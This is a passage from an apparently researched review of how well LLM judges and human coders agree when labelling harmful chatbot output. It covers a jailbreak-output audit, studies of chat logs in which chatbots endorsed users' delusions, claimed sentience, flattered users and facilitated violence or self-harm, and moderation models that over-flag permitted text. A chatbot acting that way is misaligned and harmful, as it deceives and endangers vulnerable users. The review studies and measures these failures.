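The category definition made little difference, although the experts used the same text. Bunt and colleagues' longer definitions of harm didn't help GPT-4o with patients' complaints either. The judges improved only when the rubric applied the definition to the particular prompt, which suggests that they had trouble applying a general rule to a specific case.

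The 95.3% agreement with the experts is a best case, because Hy3 both wrote the rubrics and judged the replies. The other two judges agreed with the experts only about 90% of the time. With the rubrics, the three judges agreed with each other on 93% to 95% of a larger set of replies, so those two may have agreed with the other judges more often than with the experts. If a rubric left out a harm, all three would probably miss it.

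The method also depends on knowing the prompts in advance. A benchmark can reuse a rubric for every chatbot it tests, but a moderator or incident coder rarely sees the same text twice. For their work, the scores obtained with a category definition are probably a better guide.

### The audit of 6,642 flagged outputs

The lowest scores come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026. Its central claim is that judges do little better than chance on outputs from adversarial tests, in which researchers try to get past a model's safety training. The audit covers outputs from four open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled only the 6,642 outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful.

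The labels run from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, were labeled 3 or above. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

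Changing the judges' thresholds would not have solved the problem. The researchers used the scores that the judge JailJudge gave one model's outputs to calculate how often a random harmful output would score higher than a random harmless one. The result was between 48% and 64%, depending on the type of attack, where 50% is chance.

But this result understates a judge's accuracy across all of a model's outputs. Most outputs in these tests are plain refusals, which judges usually recognise, and StrongREJECT had already removed most of those. For example, a judge that correctly classified 99% of 900 plain refusals and 55% of 100 outputs flagged by another judge would be about 95% accurate on all 1,000. The audit also leaves out any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many harmful outputs the judges would find overall.

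The claim is also too broad in referring to "LLM judges". All four judges were classifiers fine-tuned for safety, and they date from 2024 or earlier. The audit did not test a large general-purpose model with a detailed rubric, like the judges in VERA-MH and DiagSafe. Such models might also struggle with these outputs, but the audit provides no direct evidence that they do.

Another problem is that the human labels measure compliance rather than accuracy, so people could mark an output as harmful if the model tried to help, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that treats useless instructions as harmless would score lower because it defines harm differently. This can't explain StrongREJECT's many false alarms, though, because people would have marked even fewer of the flagged outputs as harmful if they had required the instructions to work.

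The labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and outside annotators who had passed a ten-item quiz labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of those labels on whether the output was harmful.

The finding about false alarms therefore still holds, at least for StrongREJECT on these tests, where nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by the annotators' standard. Its precision was low partly because harmful outputs were rare, with some methods making up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. Researchers often count a request as a success if a judge flags any of the outputs, so a method that makes more attempts can look better because it triggers more false alarms.

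When the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the method that had looked most successful in one comparison became the least successful. This correction is cruder than that of Lee, Zeng and colleagues because it removes false alarms without adding back the harm that the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged outputs is harmful.

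Errors often aren't independent, though. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously about the outputs but were mostly wrong. When three of the judges misclassified an output, the fourth usually did too. A vote among similar judges, like the one in Omni-SafetyBench, therefore gives less protection against errors than the number of judges suggests.

### Why the results differ

Agreement seems to depend more on the question raters answer than on their qualifications. VERA-MH and MHSafeEval both used mental health experts, but VERA-MH's experts worked through defined items, while MHSafeEval's gave a single verdict on harm. Six annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had an even narrower task, deciding whether a reply was an example of one particular violation. On 90 items, kappa was 0.76 between annotators and 0.71 between the annotators and the judge.

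Agreement also depends on the number of levels in the scale. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a judge and human annotators in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only options are safe and unsafe, and lower values on the full scale. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), however, judges and people gave the same score on a five-point severity scale for 84.7% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, compared with 80.9% for two people. This study had only 80 items, and exact agreement can be high if most items clearly belong at one end of the scale. Reducing a scale to two labels helps only if the dividing line is sensible, which is doubtful when "minimal concern" counts as harm.

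Much of the gap between Omni-SafetyBench and the audit probably comes from how their items were selected. Pan and colleagues drew their 500 Omni-SafetyBench replies from all the models and input types they tested, and the benchmark contains no adversarial prompts. The audit contains only outputs that one judge had already flagged, so the harmless ones tend to resemble harmful ones. MHSafeEval's sample, by contrast, has so few harmless conversations that a judge could score well without recognising any of them.

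Judges also do better on material that resembles their validation data. According to Gao, the HarmBench classifier found 97% of the harmful outputs in its own validation set. In the audit, its accuracy on answers to unmodified HarmBench requests was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the outputs. But Yang and colleagues also found that two of their 21 ways of rewriting a query reduced recall for all seven judges they tested.

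The chatbot's style can have a similar effect without any adversarial prompts. In VERA-MH, alpha between GPT-4o as judge and the clinicians' majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. GPT-4o may have favoured its own style, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations. In practice sessions, they had been less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer, more complex replies. A judge that agrees well with people on one chatbot may therefore need to be checked again before it scores another.

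## Coding harm in real chatbot conversations

Real chatbot conversations are harder to code than the replies in a safety test. They can run to thousands of messages, and a line that sounds delusional may belong to a story the user is writing. They are also private, so outsiders can rarely check the labels.

In March 2026, a Stanford-led team published a study of chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many participants came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories about "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

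### How the team labelled the messages

The researchers drafted 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Some codes describe the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others describe the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient. Each code has a definition with exclusions and examples. The code for delusional thinking, for instance, excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and religion. The code for romantic interest from the chatbot excludes a love poem that it drafts for the user to send to someone else.

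Google's Gemini read each message with a few earlier ones for context. For each code, it gave a reason, supporting quotations and a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unambiguously present). The team compared the model's labels with human labels in three rounds and revised the instructions before labelling the full collection.

For the final check, the researchers took 20 messages per code, 560 in all. Half were messages the model had flagged, and half were chosen at random. Three researchers from a group of seven labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. All seven had co-written the study and knew the codebook.

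The model agreed with the researchers' majority label slightly less than the researchers agreed with one another, even though matching a majority is easier. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority, and 0.613 among the researchers (Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two coders). Based on the published counts, two researchers gave the same label about 82% of the time, while the model matched the majority on 77.9% of messages.

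Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It flagged 299 messages, and a majority of the researchers accepted only 183 of them, a precision of 0.61. Recall was 0.96, but this is misleading because half of the test messages were ones the model had already flagged. On the other half, which was random, recall was 0.76 and precision was 0.39. Kappa on this half was 0.45 for the model and 0.56 among the researchers. These figures are rough, since the majority applied a code to only 25 of the random messages.

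### Agreement code by code

The overall kappa conceals very large differences between codes. The table shows 11 of the 28.

| Code | Kappa, model and majority | Kappa among researchers | Model's flags that the majority accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.90 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.89 | 0.79 | 13 of 14 |
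| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 | 8 of 10 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 0.49 | 0.60 | 9 of 12 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 0.40 | 0.53 | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.30 | 0.88 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 0.30 | 0.48 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 0.25 | 0.38 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims grand significance for the user or their ideas | 0.24 | 0.17 | 4 of 13 |
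| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1 of 6 |

Each kappa is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 messages. The paper also reports inconsistent values for the code on misrepresented abilities, with 0.08 and 0.45 in the main text but 0.25 and 0.38 in the appendix.

The weak codes seem to be weak for different reasons. The researchers could hardly agree on what counts as claiming grand significance or expressing friendship, so those definitions probably need work before anyone can judge the model on them. But they agreed very well on whether a chatbot had facilitated violence, and the model was wrong in seven of the ten cases it flagged.

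Some of the model's mistakes came from confusing similar codes. In one message, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife. The model labelled this as discouraging violence against others, although the message seems to be about self-harm. When the researchers reviewed some of the disagreements, they decided that the model had probably been right in a few. In one of these, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground, and two of the three researchers had not counted this as misrepresenting its abilities.

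The weak codes include some behind the study's most prominent results. The team reports that chatbots claimed grand significance for users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but the majority accepted fewer than a third of the model's flags for that code, so the true share could be much lower. The team also reports that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of cases after a user expressed violent thoughts (another passage gives the figure as 17%). The published figures don't show whether the model's flags are more accurate in that setting than in the general test.

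The test provides almost no information about one code, which covers chatbots explaining away evidence against a belief. None of the 20 test messages for this code passed the model's final threshold, and the majority applied the code to none of them. The model still applied it to 6,145 messages in the full collection.

For two rare and sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%), and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. In the 20-message test, the majority had accepted eight of ten flags for each code, so that test made the model look more accurate on violent thoughts than it was. Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but can't find messages the model missed. The team notes that people may use euphemisms for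 suicide, and ten random messages are far too few to estimate how often the model overlooks them.

### How the score cutoff changes the results

Researchers must choose a cutoff to turn the model's scores into labels. The team used a cutoff of nine for 12 codes, including all those on suicide and violence, and seven for the other 16. A score of eight is therefore enough to label a message as a claim of sentience, but not as an expression of suicidal thoughts.

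A higher cutoff usually produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Suppose a model gives 100 messages a score of nine or ten, and 80 of them show the behaviour. It gives another 60 messages a seven or eight, and 25 of those show it. With a cutoff of nine, the researchers would report 100 cases with a precision of 80%. With a cutoff of seven, they would report 160 cases and find 25 more real ones, but precision would fall to 66%. Lowering the cutoff would therefore raise the reported frequency by 60% for the same conversations and model.

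The team used messages that people had labelled to choose cutoffs that favoured precision. Even so, 39% of the flags in the final test were false alarms, so people often disagreed with the model even when it gave a high score.

Different cutoffs also make it hard to compare codes. The cutoff was nine for restating what the user had said and seven for claiming grand significance, so their similar rates (36.3% and 37.5% of chatbot messages) may not mean much. For suicidal thoughts, the two researchers read only messages that met the cutoff, so they never saw any that scored eight or less.

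The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. This seems right given the tool's false alarms, and even the broad statistics require checking how accurately the tool applies the particular code.

### Reusing the codes to test new chatbots

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned 16 of the chatbot codes into a safety test. They selected 589 conversation excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 of the participants. They gave each tested model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. An LLM judge then scored the reply with the same definitions and prompt as before.

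Every model showed some of the behaviours, but the rates differed widely. The rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20.

Moore and colleagues cite the earlier kappa of 0.566 and accuracy of 77.9% in support of their judge. But those figures describe a different judge and a different task:

| | Original study | DelusionEval |
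|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini | GPT-5.1 |
| Messages to label | Users' and chatbots' messages in the logs | New replies from 18 model configurations |
| Context in the check or test | Three earlier messages | All earlier messages in the selected conversation |
| Cutoff for harm codes | 9 | 5 |

An appendix compares the two judges on messages from the earlier work, using the 16 codes and the new cutoffs. Gemini had a higher kappa with the human majority (0.562 against 0.509), but GPT-5.1 had slightly higher accuracy (79.8% against 77.9%). This is some evidence that changing the judge made little difference. Moore and colleagues describe the comparison as background, not as a new validation.

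The earlier check therefore only partly applies to the new replies. Eight researchers confirmed that the selected conversations showed the intended behaviours, but the paper reports no human labels for the new replies. Most of the original messages came from GPT-4o, and a judge may do better or worse with another model's style, as Bentley and colleagues found in their suicide-risk test. The cutoff is also lower. DelusionEval counts a reply with a score of five, which the prompt describes as "borderline or ambiguous", as facilitating or discouraging harm, while the original study would have ignored it.

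The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 mini and Grok. Smaller differences are less certain, especially on codes where the judge agreed poorly with people. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours in 27.0% of replies and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13.6%, but part of that gap comes from expressions of friendship, the code on which the original judge's kappa with people was only 0.03. The published confidence intervals account for differences between participants and conversations but not for the judge's errors.

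In one of the main findings, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, up from 30.0%. The judge apparently read the extra messages too, since it processed about as much text as the chatbot. Nobody has tested the judge against people at coding replies that follow hundreds of messages, so some of the increase could come from the judge.

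### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Chatbot companies can study far more conversations than any university team. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of concern:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
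| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs while the message figure also includes implicit ones, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would report signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages even if no user had any. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, says it accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop. In a later update on recognising risk, OpenAI notes that signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

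OpenAI's 2025 report gives human agreement only for rating ChatGPT's replies. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This is percentage agreement, which, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for chance. OpenAI doesn't say how often clinicians agree on which users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, or how often its detection system matches their judgments.

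### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. They also coded four risk factors, including emotional attachment to Claude.

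A researcher helped set the boundaries between levels by rating examples generated by a Claude model, until the model judged the boundary clear enough. In the study itself, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on each of the seven scales.

Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it validated the ratings against human labels. One person labelled 50 conversations, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as that person 74.3% of the time and was within one level 96.3% of the time. Sharma and colleagues call this high agreement, but with a single labeller there is no agreement between human coders to compare it with. They also don't report kappa.

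The figure for ratings within one level is particularly weak evidence. On a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The measure also counts a mix-up between "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, even though many of the study's results include only conversations rated moderate or severe.

Fifty conversations are also too few to show whether very low rates are accurate. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated one in a hundred of those conversations as severe, false positives could account for nearly the whole figure. Ruling that out would take many more labelled conversations.

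The researchers tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It removed 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This figure measures agreement between two Claude models, so it doesn't count cases that both missed. The sample was also unusual, since the filter kept about 22% of it but only 7% of the conversations in the main study.

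Another set of labels marked conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened, for example because the user expressed regret. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions for these labels until its answers matched theirs on a handful of examples. They argue that false alarms must be rare because the model flagged so few conversations. The low count limits false alarms as a share of all conversations, but many of the 0.048% flagged as cases where users had actually adopted distorted beliefs could still be false alarms.

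### What outsiders cannot verify

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, published their codebook, prompts and agreement figures for each code, but not the full logs. They offer anonymised excerpts to researchers who sign a data agreement, who can then recode part of the material and test a different judge.

Outsiders don't have the conversations behind OpenAI's estimates or the detailed definitions of the labels. They also don't know the detector's precision and recall, so they can't tell whether the true number of users in distress is higher or lower than the estimate. If a later estimate is lower, they won't be able to tell whether users' wellbeing improved or the detector changed.

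Anthropic published its prompts, so researchers can try them on other conversations, but those results may not apply to Claude's users, whose conversations remain private. No one at Anthropic read the raw conversations in the main study, and the researchers interpreted them using summaries written by Claude. This protects users' privacy, but it also means nobody checked each severe case, whereas the Stanford-led team individually confirmed cases of suicidal and violent thoughts.

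Anthropic uses a similar method more widely. In a research tool called Anthropic Insights, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample. According to Anthropic, another small model scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm so that Claude.ai can direct users to support. To measure how many people in danger that model misses, outsiders would need a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

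## Experiments that change the rule or the wording

A model that agrees with trained coders on ordinary items may be applying the category as written or a general sense of what is harmful. A death threat breaks almost any policy, so a model that ignored the policy would still label it correctly. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the rule but not the text and checking whether the label changes when it should. They can also change the wording but not the meaning and check whether the label stays the same.

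*LPG* (2026) tested whether small models follow the rules they are given. The researchers gave each model a list of rules and material that broke at least one, then deleted only the broken rule, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a safety model built to enforce user-supplied rules, switched only 36% of the time. It evidently kept flagging much of the material for reasons no longer in its instructions.

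### One text, three criteria

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models label the same texts under each of three criteria, a method they call DECO. The appearance criterion forbids sensitive language that is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allows mild or passing uses. The intention criterion forbids texts whose author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The demonstration criterion forbids practical guidance or details specific enough to imitate, but allows texts that only ask for guidance.

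Suppose a news report quotes at length the racist slurs that a man shouted on a bus. The report is unsafe by appearance, because slurs dominate the text. It is safe by intention, because the reporter doesn't endorse them, and safe by demonstration, because it doesn't explain a method. A model that reacts to slurs would label the report unsafe by all three criteria. It could still score well on intention across a whole collection if most of the texts containing slurs were written by people who meant them.

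The researchers therefore also scored answers in pairs. For each pair of criteria, they took the texts that should get different labels under the two criteria and counted how often a model got both labels right. A model that ignores the criterion scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

The table gives the results on 20,000 public comments from the Civil Comments collection. The "merged" column uses the collection's original labels, which combine all kinds of harm.

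| Model | Recall, merged | Recall, appearance | Recall, intention | Recall, demonstration | Both right when intention and demonstration differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 31% |

Gemini's accuracy on the intention criterion was 0.92, but it missed three-quarters of the comments that were unsafe by that criterion. The demonstration figures probably come from very few comments, since all four are multiples of a quarter.

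The models have similar pair scores for different reasons. Few of these comments contain instructions, so nearly all the pairs in the last column involve hostile comments without any. Gemini usually failed by calling such a comment safe both times. Llama recognised the hostility much more often, but tended to call the comment unsafe for demonstration too.

Scores were even lower on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, where the models got both answers right for 6% to 17% of these pairs. When one user asked how to kill a person and get away with it, Llama called the message unsafe by both criteria, although the message contains no guidance.

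The models had the opposite problem on appearance. They found most of the comments with severe language, but they also flagged so many mild ones that their accuracy on Civil Comments was only 0.57 to 0.63. In another collection, at least one model flagged a post that called a *Fast and Furious* film "a load of shite".

### How good the DECO labels are

No person labelled the full collections by these criteria. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For intention, a text is unsafe if

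harm theme > 3, endorsement > 3, and endorsement − distance > 2

where "distance" measures how far the author criticises or neutrally reports the subject. The news report about the bus might score 6 for harm theme, 0 for endorsement and 9 for distance, which makes it safe.

Some formulas fit the criteria poorly. Under one formula, a text with a harmful theme is unsafe by demonstration if it scores above 4 for either instructions or vividness. A graphic report of a stabbing could therefore count as a demonstration, although it would be safe under the models' prompt.

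The intention labels have a similar weakness. In one comment that models missed, the commenter complained about Somali immigrants and wrote, "Why on Earth would we want more of them?" The comment is plainly hostile, but the question in the prompt was whether the author encourages harmful behaviour, and a reader could reasonably say that opposing immigration doesn't qualify.

Five people with a background in language research checked 200 texts. Their majority judgment matched the derived labels 82% of the time on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. However, their guidelines were longer than the models' prompts and included many examples, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels fit the shorter prompts.

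Errors in the intention labels could also greatly affect recall. Gemini's accuracy and recall imply that at most about 11% of the Civil Comments were unsafe by intention. If the formula wrongly marked just a few percent of the harmless comments as unsafe, those comments could be a large share of the cases Gemini "missed". The scores of 0.92 and 0.25 also use different reference labels, so the fall between them doesn't measure how much worse the model became.

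The evidence that models confuse intention with demonstration is stronger. The check supports the demonstration labels, and pair scores on ToxicChat stayed low when the researchers tightened or loosened the thresholds.

### Several harms in one text

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on two tasks. In one, the models had to identify every violation in a text from a list of 12 categories. Four-fifths of the 980 unsafe texts had more than one label, partly because the researchers used another model, Grok 3, to merge shorter texts into longer ones.

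Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of only 0.54, so it did much worse on rare categories than on common ones. Insults appear in 575 of the texts and drug abuse in 34. A moderator who relied on such a model would remove many of the right posts but record only the most obvious reason for each, and would undercount rarer harms.

Some of these misses may be errors in the reference labels. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) set those labels by majority vote, and people decided only when all three disagreed. One example concerns white Americans who breed fighting dogs "to make money for drugs". Its reference labels are race and drug abuse, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose race alone, which Dong and colleagues present as a missed violation. However, the prompt defined drug abuse as encouraging, glorifying or teaching drug use or trafficking,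 and the sentence does none of these, so the models' answer seems to fit the definition better than the reference labels do. In a category with only 34 examples, a few such mistakes would noticeably lower macro-F1.

### Rules that permit what models usually forbid

The other GMP task gave models 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each for an imaginary platform. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed. The table shows the average F1 of six models that the researchers tested both without examples and with two worked examples in the prompt.

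| Platform | What the rules forbid | F1, no examples | F1, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults, immoral behaviour, hate over nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| News livestream | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion, class discrimination, immoral behaviour | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Esports chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, disability discrimination | 0.51 | 0.53 |
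| Coding forum | All hate, prejudice about gender or nationality, insults about appearance | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The models did best on shopping reviews, where the rules are closest to ordinary standards of politeness. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the reviews but 0.51 on the esports chat, where the rules allow most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training overrides the rules when a text sounds offensive.

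This may be partly right, but precision would have fallen anyway, because far fewer texts break the esports rules. A model that flagged 90% of forbidden texts and 20% of permitted ones would have a precision of 0.75 if 40% of the texts broke the rules, and 0.53 if 20% did. Those figures are close to GPT-4.1's, even though this hypothetical model applies both sets of rules equally well. Rarity is a less likely explanation for the low scores on the coding forum, whose rules forbid several common kinds of text. There the models had to distinguish prejudice, which the rules forbid, from ordinary insults, which the rules allow.

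The models flagged a lot of permitted text. DeepSeek-V3.1's average precision across the four platforms was 0.44, so more than half its flags were typically wrong. GPT-4o mini flagged a crude insult to a woman that the rules allowed, with the explanation that the rules did not permit insults. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the same text correctly.

The same three-model committee also produced the labels for this task, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If all three models wrongly label something as forbidden, another model that correctly follows the rule will be marked wrong. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only about 0.6 against labels they had helped create. Their answers probably depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

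### Newer models and more complicated rules

Most models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies. The simplest had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed such rules in invented terms, so a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The models had to list every rule the conversation broke, usually about six.

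GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list for 54% of conversations under the simple policy, 35% with exceptions and conditions, and 13% with invented terms. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58%, 30% and 14%. Requiring an exact list is a strict standard, and the reference labels limit how well any model can score. Other models wrote the material and voted on the labels, and experts checked only a sample and agreed with more than 90% of it. If 3% of the labels were wrong, about four in ten of the 16-rule lists would contain an error. Label errors can't easily explain the fall to 13%, though, because the hardest policy had only about twice as many rules.

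GPT-5.5 also made some of the same mistakes as the older models. It sometimes treated a harmful statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had rejected it. When a policy included an exception, models often reacted to one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and overlooked context showing that the exception didn't apply. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly on the two harder policies.

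Training on many different policies may reduce the problem. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 88.4% accuracy on policies of 51 to 100 rules and identified exactly the right rules 77.2% of the time. The test set was made for the same project, so these results may not carry over to policies written by other people.

### The same meaning in different words

A model that applies a category consistently should give an answer the same label after translation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 300 questions that called for advice in regulated fields or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects. They translated every question and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, then asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about each answer. The table shows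 how consistently each judge labeled the same answer safe or unsafe across the six languages.

| Judge | Regulated fields: alpha (raw agreement) | Violence: alpha (raw agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) |
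| GPT-4o mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) |

In regulated fields, Command-A's judgments matched across languages about 99% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It called nearly every answer safe, and when it judged an answer unsafe in one language, it rarely did so in the others.

The judges were more consistent on violence partly because GPT-4o mini mostly refused those questions or gave standard warnings, which are easy to recognise in any language. The violence sample is also much smaller.

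The judges disagreed with each other more than a single judge disagreed with itself across languages. On English answers in regulated fields, alpha for safety among the six judges was −0.04, compared with 0.60 on violence. Haiku labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges usually labeled it safe. Judges were prompted only to rate whether the response was safe, so both readings are defensible, and a codebook would have to specify which one to use.

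The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write ten variations of each answer in regulated fields. Alpha for safety across the rewrites ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. These figures are less informative because some rewrites changed the meaning. One strengthened the endorsement and another made it more cautious, so a judge could reasonably reach a different verdict on safety or warnings.

These results don't measure accuracy, because no person labelled the answers. GPT-4o mini was perfectly consistent in regulated fields because it rated every answer safe. But translation can expose a mistake. Gemini rated the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though that lacked them too.

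Changes to the layout of a codebook can have similar effects. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested open-weight models on coding political events. Clearer definitions and examples raised average macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, much as fuller policy text had helped on Bluesky. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the labels on a sample of 312. The models also did poorly when the category names were given different definitions, which suggests that they relied partly on what the names usually mean. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had already found that the order of categories affected every model it tested. Neither study concerns harm, but harm categories have familiar names too, and a codebook often defines "violence" or "hate" more narrowly than everyday speech does.

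### Which way the errors go

Models' best-documented error is flagging text for its wording rather than its meaning. The results on appearance and permitted insults support this, as does *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. Kappa between the models and the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for a slur reclaimed by Black speakers. One safety model, WildGuard, flagged every friendly or proud use as harmful.

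The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group when they answered, which a post alone often doesn't reveal. WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and most of the models date from 2024.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3 worse. The models' explanations soon began using words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", even where their decisions had not improved. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But it did so by lowering the harm scores for hateful posts as well as friendly ones, so the model became more lenient but not much better at telling them apart.

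Models also miss harmful intent that a writer only implies, at least in public comments. This finding depends more on DECO's imperfect labels. On ToxicChat, however, three of the four models wrongly flagged harmful intent more often than they missed it. The same reliance on surface language could explain both results, because messages to chatbots often mention crimes or sex openly, while hostile comments about immigrants may contain no offensive word.

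A third likely weakness is that models miss rare categories, although the GMP labels leave the size of this problem uncertain. It matters most for people who use a model's labels to watch for unusual harms, because a low count could mean that a harm is rare or that the model seldom applies the label.

It is less clear that models resist policy changes in one particular direction. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small models decide whether to remove or allow medical claims, first with no policy and then with a looser or stricter one. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 69% of its removals under the looser policy but only 10% of its approvals under the stricter one. Barreto and colleagues interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance to the new policy, but they counted every initial removal or approval as conflicting with that policy, even if it was still correct. For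 example, the stricter policy allows claims that mainstream medicine supports, so a model that followed it perfectly would keep many of its approvals.

### Whether people pass the same tests

None of these experiments tested trained coders on the same rule changes and reported their scores beside the models'. People can also fall back on a general sense of harm, as some of the DICES raters did when they judged the user instead of the chatbot.

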